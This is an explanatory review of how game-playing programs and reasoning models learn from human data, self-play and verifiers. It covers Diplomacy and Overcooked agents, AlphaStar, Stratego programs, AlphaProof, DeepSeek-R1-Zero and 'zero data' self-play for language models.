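In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the rules are designed to prevent anyone from winning without help. The game is zero-sum, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to coordinate through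 their moves alone.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without human games. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but it used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. Because Diplomacy players move simultaneously, DORA replaced tree search with a calculation that looked one turn ahead and found an approximate equilibrium among the proposed moves. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck.

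In tests of the seven-player game, one copy of a program played among six copies of another. If the two programs play equally well, the single copy should score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search. The human-started program in the table began with networks trained on human games and then improved its evaluations through self-play.

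| Single copy | Six copies | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot also did poorly among DORAs, which suggests that DORA's low score among SearchBots was not simply due to weakness. DORA also scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Six copies of one program may coordinate unusually well, which would put any outsider at a disadvantage, but the human-started program overcame any such disadvantage among SearchBots.

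The games between the two DORA runs are the best evidence that mismatched conventions cause the difficulty. Both runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the two runs had reached different equilibria. Two players who want to attack a third, for instance, must agree on which unit attacks and which supports it. Either arrangement may work, but a support order is wasted if the partner makes a different move.

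### Keeping the program close to human play

Jacob and colleagues addressed this by adding a penalty for departing from human play. Their search looks for a policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) · q(a) - λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

The first sum is the expected result, where q(a) is the value of move a given what the other players do. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and τ, a policy trained to imitate people. A larger λ penalizes departures from human play more heavily. The search applies the same rule to the other players, so it also models them as staying fairly close to human play.

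Grill and colleagues had found that AlphaGo Zero's visit counts approximately optimize a similar objective, but with the two policies in the divergence swapped. AlphaGo Zero's prior changes with each round of training and can drift away from any starting point, whereas the human policy τ stays fixed.

If the values are fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(q(a)/λ). Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%. If the moves are equally good, the program keeps these proportions whatever λ is. If B is worth 0.1 more, the program plays B 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time with λ = 0.01. The program therefore abandons a human convention only when another move is sufficiently better relative to λ.

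In no-press Diplomacy, the search with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it outperformed search without the penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, so a small pull towards human play made the program stronger in this setting. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

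Bakhtin and colleagues used the penalty during self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. They varied λ so that some simulated players stayed close to human play while others pursued the best result more freely. Diplodocus played with a low λ, so it learned strong moves for games in which many of the other players behave much like people.

Several programs with the same network design played test games in a pool of other programs, and four of them also played in a tournament with people. Each tournament game had one program and six anonymous human players.

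| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point for self-play | 15% | – |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, plus a fixed human policy to propose moves in self-play | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Model of the other six players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout self-play, with a lower minimum λ | 29% | 26% |
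| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout self-play, with a higher minimum λ | 28% | 27% |

In the tournament's Elo ratings, the two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. Each program played only 50 games, so the scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly show that it is better than BRBot. Diplodocus's advantage over DORA is much larger.

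DNVI is the closest of these programs to AlphaGo Master, since it began from human games and then continued with unrestricted self-play. It did only slightly better than DORA, and its play moved away from human play during training. Self-play can erase the conventions that a Diplomacy program needs to cooperate with people, while losing the influence of human games may not matter in Go.

### Cooking with a human partner

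Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks work in the same kitchen for a shared score. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points.

The researchers recorded about 16 human games per kitchen, split them into two sets, and used the first set to train a model that imitated people. They then trained one program to work with this model and others to work with copies of themselves or a small population of similar programs. They first tested each program with another human model, trained on the second set. The self-play programs did very well with their own copies, but with the human model they struggled to match even a program that only imitated people. The program trained with a human model did much better.

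The result was weaker with real people. Sixty participants each played five kitchens with one type of program. The program trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers had excluded 41 games, including many in which people were not trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues think people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the self-play program's habits, which the simulated partner couldn't do.

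Like driving on one side of the road, these habits worked only if everyone shared them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play program usually acted as if everyone would move round in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only one, and it sometimes stood waiting for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other.

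A program can also learn to work with such partners without human recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse (2021) trained a program to cooperate with a population of self-play programs, including copies saved earlier in their training. With human partners, it scored significantly higher than programs trained by self-play or with a human model. This may be because a program trained with many conventions does not need to know in advance which one its partner uses. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives some support to this explanation. In its games with people, 2,349 of 5,000 situations fitted one particular convention with a probability above 50%, and people did not all follow the same one.

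But a population of programs that all try to get the highest score leaves out some kinds of human partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, even though onion soup is worth more. A program trained by Strouse's method ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soups worthless. Training with partners that have various preferences could help, but someone has to think of the preferences first. Small kitchens also allow far fewer conventions than Diplomacy does. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that no method of this kind had proved competitive with people in a large cooperative game.

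### Human replays in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. A match between two players is zero-sum, so in theory a program doesn't need human conventions to play it well. DeepMind still relied heavily on human replays for AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

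The difficulty in StarCraft II was exploration, because AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and a game takes thousands of steps. Suppose it has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might be even better, but it will lose more often if it builds them and uses them clumsily, so training discourages it from trying again. To discover their value, it would have to carry out a long sequence of unfamiliar actions correctly by chance.

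AlphaStar used human replays in three ways. It first learned a policy by imitating them. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized when its action probabilities departed from the imitation policy's. In some games it also received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses in a smaller experiment on one map, with both sides playing the same race.

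| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the game's easiest built-in opponent, "very easy", is rated 418. Without human data, the program remained weaker than that opponent. Starting from imitation made it much stronger, but reinforcement learning added only 84 points until training included the penalty for straying from human play. As in Diplomacy, human data helped most when it continued to influence training after the start.

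The penalty has much the same form in both games, but Diplodocus needed it to stay compatible with human players, while AlphaStar needed it mainly to keep trying different strategies. The purposes overlap a little, because Vinyals and colleagues also wanted AlphaStar to cope with strategies human opponents were likely to use.

The experiment used one learning method and a fixed limit of 10¹⁰ steps, and each program in AlphaStar's full training run started from imitation (DeepMind, 2019). These results therefore don't rule out that self-play could master StarCraft II without replays. Even with human data, AlphaStar could still be beaten. Garisto (2019) quotes one observer who considered it "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

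### Exploring without human games

OpenAI Five, the subject of *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learned the team game Dota 2 through self-play without human data, but it still relied on human knowledge of what tends to lead to a win. OpenAI used that knowledge in a shaped reward, which makes exploration easier by giving points for useful steps as well as for winning. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this reward as carefully designed by experts.

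Dota 2 has five players on each side, but it is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game when teammates are trained together, because they share all their information and can share a convention that no one else knows. Mixed teams of people and programs have also done well, but Carroll and colleagues caution that this may reflect the programs' individual skill more than good coordination.

DORA faced a similar exploration problem in Diplomacy, where a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. In one position, only two of Austria's actions would dislodge an important French unit, and a random choice would find one about once in a million attempts. DORA looked for new actions by taking good ones and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. In the two-player version, this raised its Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, while adding random actions raised it only to 956. The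 method relies on the designers' knowledge that neighbouring units often need to act together, but it uses no human games or shaped reward.

Stratego shows how far self-play can go in a game with hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. A good player has to bluff and vary their moves, because a program that settles on one best move becomes predictable. Hidden information can also make self-play cycle through strategies without improving, which didn't happen with AlphaGo Zero.

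*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play and used no search. It reached human expert level and, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ranked third among players on the online games platform Gravon.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, went further with Ataraxos, which also started from scratch. To keep self-play from cycling, they matched the size of each policy update to the strength of a penalty that stabilises learning, and reduced both as training progressed. They trained another network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, using self-play games in which its guesses could be checked against the actual pieces. During a match, Ataraxos samples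 possible arrangements of those pieces and plays out its candidate moves against each one.

Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The series lasted three weeks, so he had time to look for weaknesses, while the program didn't adapt to him. These 20 games show that self-play can produce a superhuman Stratego program without human games, but they can't rule out a hidden fault like KataGo's.

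Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to set new records in Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other hints. Hanabi records usually come from copies of one program playing together, which can easily share conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention earlier programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. A higher score among copies doesn't make such a code easier for people to follow.

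A recent result also weakens the case that real-time strategy games require human replays. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for Generals.io, where players move armies across a partly hidden map. The program learned through self-play for seven days on four GPUs, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Generals.io has far fewer kinds of units and actions than StarCraft II, so self-play is less likely to miss an entire way of playing.

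## Can theorem provers and language models learn beyond human data in the same way?

In every game discussed so far, the rules determine the legal moves and the winner. Most questions that people ask a language model have no such rules, and mathematics has no second player. A self-training loop for reasoning therefore has to replace the rules, the search and the opponent in AlphaGo Zero's loop.

A verifier replaces the rules of the game. The verifier is a program that checks answers automatically, such as a proof checker, unit tests for code, or a comparison with a known answer. The search can be any method that uses extra computation to find better answers than the model's first attempt.

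The opponent is the hardest part of self-play to replace. An opponent of equal strength keeps every game at the right difficulty as the program improves. A theorem doesn't get harder when the prover gets better, so training needs a steady supply of new problems. The table compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

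| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides success | Rules of Go | Proof checker | Mainly a comparison with a known answer |
| Search in training | Tree search over moves | Tree search over proof steps | Several complete answers to each question |
| Source of problems | Games against itself | About 80 million formal statements, mostly translated from human problems | Questions with known answers |
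| Network at the start | Random | Trained on code, mathematical text and human proofs | Trained on human text |

### Sampling, checking and retraining

Expert iteration in Hex relied on tree search to find better moves for the network to copy. Language models can use a simpler version of this method. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for each question in a training set. They fine-tuned the original model on the attempts that reached the correct answer, used the improved model to write new attempts, and repeated the process. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

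Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem. It chooses method A 70% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, and it chooses method B 30% of the time and succeeds in 60%. In 100 attempts, it gets about 7 correct answers with A and 18 with B. If it learns to copy the proportions of A and B among these 25 correct answers, it will choose A 28% of the time and B 72%. The table continues the example for another round, assuming each method's success rate stays the same.

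| Model | Chooses A | Chooses B | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| After one round | 28% | 72% | 46% |
| After two rounds | 6% | 94% | 57% |

In general, if the model chooses method m with probability p(m) and succeeds with probability s(m), the new probability is

p(m) · s(m) / Σ p(n) · s(n)

where the sum runs over all methods n. The overall success rate rises by the variance of s divided by its mean, which is 0.0525 / 0.25 = 0.21 in the first round. A variance can't be negative, so sampling and checking is a policy-improvement operator, like AlphaGo Zero's search. The improvement stops when all the methods that the model still uses succeed equally often.

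This guarantee covers only what the verifier checks. If it checks only the final answer, a lucky guess or a faulty argument can end up in the training data. The loop also can't copy a method it never tries. If a third method always works but the model chooses it only once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will miss it about 99% of the time. AlphaGo's search could similarly miss a good move that has a very low prior.

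### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof is AlphaZero's closest counterpart in mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Lean keeps track of what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. The prover changes this state by applying tactics, which are short commands that can, for example, simplify an equation or split a goal in two.

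AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the proof state as text, proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The tree search uses nearly the same selection formula as AlphaZero, with several changes to suit proofs. Because a tactic can be almost any text, AlphaProof can't give a prior to every option, as a Go program can for every legal move. It samples a few tactics from the network, discards those that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same state. It samples more tactics in states that the search visits often.

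A Go player needs only one good move in each position, but when a proof splits into two goals, AlphaProof must prove both. It values such a state by the harder goal and favours that goal in the search. If one goal needs three more tactics and the other eight, the value of the state is -8. AlphaProof also doesn't have to wait for an opponent's move, so it runs a single search until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

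AlphaGo Zero learned from the visit counts of every self-play search. AlphaProof learns only from searches that end in a proof or a disproof. Its network learns to predict the tactics in the finished proof and how many remain at each step. Its training is therefore more like sampling and checking than AlphaGo Zero's was, even though it also uses tree search.

### Human data in AlphaProof

AlphaProof depends on human work at every stage of its training.

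| Stage | Human material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public code and mathematical text | About 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Fine-tuning | Steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs | About 300,000 steps |
| Source of problems | Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million |
| Training the translator | Problems that experts translated into Lean | About 2,500 |
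| Reinforcement learning | The Mathlib steps again | 10% of each training batch |

The last row means that human proofs kept influencing the network during the main training loop. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play similarly kept human data influencing its training, while AlphaGo Master used human games only as a starting point.

Hubert and colleagues note that theorem proving has no single starting position from which self-play can reach all the others. They therefore used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million human problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, the model's first translation was correct 60% of the time.

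These errors did limited harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, and Lean accepted only valid arguments either way, so a bad translation could waste time but couldn't teach the network a false theorem. A scheduling program favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed longer searches after failures. This helped match the difficulty of the problems to AlphaProof's ability, as an equally strong opponent does in Go.

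The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero didn't need this step because its next problem was the next position in the game.

### AlphaProof's results

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean: high-school competition problems (miniF2F), non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition.

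| Average computation per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier program in the comparison had solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. The extra training in the last two rows is for problems that a long search can't solve. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on these before trying the original again. This is the closest AlphaProof comes to making up its own problems, but the language model learned from human text and worked from 791 example pairs.

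At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the non-geometry problems by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

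AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. On past IMO problems, it solved 75.7% in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics, even with extra training. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where 33.3% of its first translations were correct. Poor practice problems may therefore have held AlphaProof back, though combinatorics could also be harder to prove in Lean.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

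Lean can check only formal proofs, while language models usually reason in ordinary language. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report training DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. Like AlphaGo Zero's developers, they argue that copying people limits performance, and they add that human habits may limit exploration. They started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had been trained only to predict text, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a simple format.

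The training method compares several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about -0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

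On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model also wrote longer answers over time and more often checked its work or tried another approach, although no one had shown it examples of this.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to start from a base model trained on human text, whereas a Go program can start from random play. A game between two random Go players still has a winner under Tromp-Taylor scoring, so even the first games provide a training signal. A language model with random parameters would almost never answer a mathematics question correctly, so nearly all its answers would get the same reward of zero. The base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward.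 The pretraining data also affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of that data, in the same answer.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one missing in Go. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | After the human-like examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
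|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

The model with the human-like start scored slightly lower in mathematics and science, but higher in programming and following instructions. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop in reasoning to the small number of examples. Training also encouraged this second model to keep to one language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. The results give little support to the idea that human demonstrations do general, lasting harm. After two more stages of training, the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on the AIME.

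### Tree search in ordinary language

DeepSeek had also tried MCTS and given it up. In the first version of the DeepSeek-R1 report, from January 2025, the team gave two main reasons. A language model writes one token at a time, and its possible continuations multiply much faster than the moves in chess. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences, over 200 times the number of three-move openings in Go. The team limited how far the search could expand from each point, but this could trap the model in a poor line of reasoning.

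The other difficulty was training a value model to judge accurately, at each step, how promising an unfinished answer is. The search relies on these estimates, and without better ones it couldn't keep producing the better targets that AlphaGo Zero's loop depends on. The team still thought MCTS could improve answers at test time when paired with a trained value model.

AlphaProof avoids much of this difficulty because Lean divides a proof into meaningful steps, called tactics, each containing many tokens. Lean immediately rejects invalid tactics, and the proof state shows exactly what remains to be proved. By contrast, a half-finished argument in ordinary language may contain a mistake that no program can detect.

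Other researchers have made tree search work in less formal settings. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, had a small language model write Python code with each step of its reasoning and discarded steps whose code failed to run. They trained a second model to tell better steps from worse ones rather than give each step an exact value. After four rounds of search and retraining, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on a standard set of competition problems. Later that year, *DeepSearch* added MCTS to the reinforcement learning of a small reasoning model and reported slightly better accuracy than longer training without search, using less computation. DeepSeek's failure therefore doesn't rule out tree search for language models, but the clearest successes have used a program to check individual steps.

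### New ability or a sharper base model?

In the two-method example, training raised the model's success rate from 25% to 57% by making it choose its better method more often, without teaching it anything new. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers does more than this for real language models.

They usually test it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

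pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem X in 30% of attempts and problem Y in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves X in 95% of attempts but never solves Y. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only X. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

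In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They conclude that current training mostly makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

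Guessing could explain part of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. They also read answers to some of the hardest mathematics problems and found correct reasoning in most cases.

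A group at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, it still beat the trained model when both were given many attempts (high k), as Yue and colleagues had found.

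*ProRL* also has weaknesses as evidence. Its starting model had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the paper doesn't compare against a plain base model. A model that fails 256 times in a row could also still have a true success rate as high as about 1%.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used artificial problems to control what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could reliably solve. It added little on problems the model had already mastered or that were far too hard for it.

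The distinction between new ability and sharpening also depends on how many attempts one allows. A random Go player gives every legal move some probability, so it would eventually play a perfect game. If unlimited attempts are allowed, then, AlphaGo Zero's training only sharpened its random starting policy. But a player that makes about 75 moves in a game, with about 250 choices for each, would need around 10¹⁸⁰ attempts to play a particular sequence at random. In practice, a model can't produce a solution that it would need billions of attempts to find.

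AlphaProof provides some evidence that a loop with search can go beyond what its starting model could reach. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach this level even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where the base model could match the trained one if given extra attempts. One possible reason for the difference is that AlphaProof trained on far more problems and could combine steps from easy proofs in harder ones.

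### Self-play with "zero data"

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still relied on people for most of their problems. In several newer methods, a language model writes its own problems. One copy of the model, the challenger, proposes them, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. This is often called "zero data" training, but both copies start from a model pretrained on human text.

*Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero*, both from 2025, differ mainly in how they check answers and reward the challenger. Absolute Zero uses programming tasks and finds the correct answers by running the code. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) write both rewards in terms of p, the solver's success rate. Absolute Zero rewards the challenger with 1 - p, or 0 if the solver always fails. R-Zero's reward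 is 1 - 2 · |p - 1/2|, less a penalty for repeated questions. A question that the solver gets right 10% of the time earns 0.9 in Absolute Zero but at most 0.2 in R-Zero, where the reward is highest for questions the solver gets right half the time.

If R-Zero's solver makes the same error in most of its attempts at a question, the wrong answer wins the vote and training makes the error more likely. R-Zero's reward also steers the challenger towards questions on which the solver's answers vary, where the most common answer may be least reliable. Similarly, KataGo's self-play could reinforce its misjudgement of large rings because nothing outside the loop corrected it.

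Yu and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions became less varied during training. A measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure later recovered, but mostly because the questions had become much longer. Their method, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human examples each time it writes a question. It also trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. The human examples came from a random 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a set of 232,000 questions.

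| Training method | Human questions used | Average score, 4-billion-parameter model | Average score, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | None | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few's questions stayed about as varied and as long as they were at the start. The larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, which used all the human questions, but the smaller one remained well behind it. R-Few's gain over R-Zero comes partly from the human examples and partly from selecting questions by difficulty. Without this selection, the larger model's average mathematics score fell from 71.0 to 69.1.

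Human text can also add variety to the problems a model writes for itself. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes small interactive environments as Python programs, each with a hint, and then learns to solve them. Its reward for designing an environment is its score with the hint minus its score without it. If it scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the design earns 0.5. A task earns nothing if it is impossible even with the hint or easy without it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the best one using fixed environments by 5.3 points on average. Liu and colleagues found it critical to base the environments on documents from a large pretraining corpus. They argue that a model without such documents can't set itself challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors.

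Outside mathematics and code, there is usually no verifier. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a judge model alongside the challenger and solver. To avoid training the judge on its own judgments, they assume that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. The method kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with got worse after two. But the "zero data" judge began as a ready-made model for scoring answers, and the two assumptions may not always hold.

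*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly pretraining affects the questions a model invents. Several models each wrote 1,000 requests without seeing any examples, and the topics differed clearly from model to model. On a measure of the effective number of distinct kinds of request, the two most varied models scored 12.0 and 11.1. A set of 175 sample instructions scored 20.0, and using the whole set to guide a model raised its score to 29.1. A model that writes its own questions therefore starts with those its training text has made familiar, rather than exploring all possible questions evenly.

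### Starting from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* and started both models with random parameters. Their generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language. A computer runs each program, and the learner tries to predict its output one byte at a time. The output can be any sequence a program can compute. Every program runs, so even a random generator produces something to learn from. This solves the problem that would stop DeepSeek-R1-Zero's method from working with a random network.

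The difficulty is choosing a reward for the generator. Rewarding outputs that are hard to predict would favour random bytes, which are as hard as possible but teach nothing. Instead, Cowsik and colleagues compare two directions in the space of the learner's parameters. One is the gradient g, the direction in which the new output would change the parameters. The other is d, the change in the parameters since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is

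r = | Σ gᵢ · wᵢ · dᵢ |

where i runs over the parameters and wᵢ is a scaling factor from the training algorithm. Suppose there are only two parameters, both scaling factors are 1, and recent training has changed the first by 1 and the second not at all. An output with a gradient of 0.5 for the first parameter earns 0.5, while one that affects only the second earns nothing. The generator therefore learns to write programs that extend what the learner has recently been able to learn.

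The learner was then tested on text, images, sound, DNA and code without being trained on any of them. Its prediction error fell steadily as the computation C spent on self-play increased, following the formula E + A · C^(-b). E is the error that remains however long training continues, and b measures how quickly the rest shrinks as C grows.

| Data | b with self-play | b in earlier work with training on real data |
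|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Code in C | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

A b of 0.123 means that ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above E. Despite the similar exponents, self-play predicts text less well than training on text does, because its E is higher. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by distinguishing universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent facts about a particular world. Self-play can teach the learner that sequences often repeat, but not which words English uses. For the same reason, a program that has never seen a human driver can't know which side of the road people use.

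Drawing programs at random from a fixed distribution, instead of training the generator, made the error fall much more slowly. The trained generator produced a program for a geometric sequence (1, 3, 9, 27, 81) by round 256 and one for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. A sample of 164 million random programs contained neither. Human knowledge still helped where it fitted the data. Artificial grammars that people had designed to resemble the nested structure of language worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

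Real data also played a small part in the self-play experiment. Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rates, the batch size and one other setting by measuring the models' error on web text and DNA, though they never trained them on either. They acknowledge that this leaks a limited amount of information. The results for web text and DNA are therefore less independent than the others. They also chose the reward after trying several in small experiments. AlphaGo Zero's developers had similarly tuned its search using results from earlier runs.

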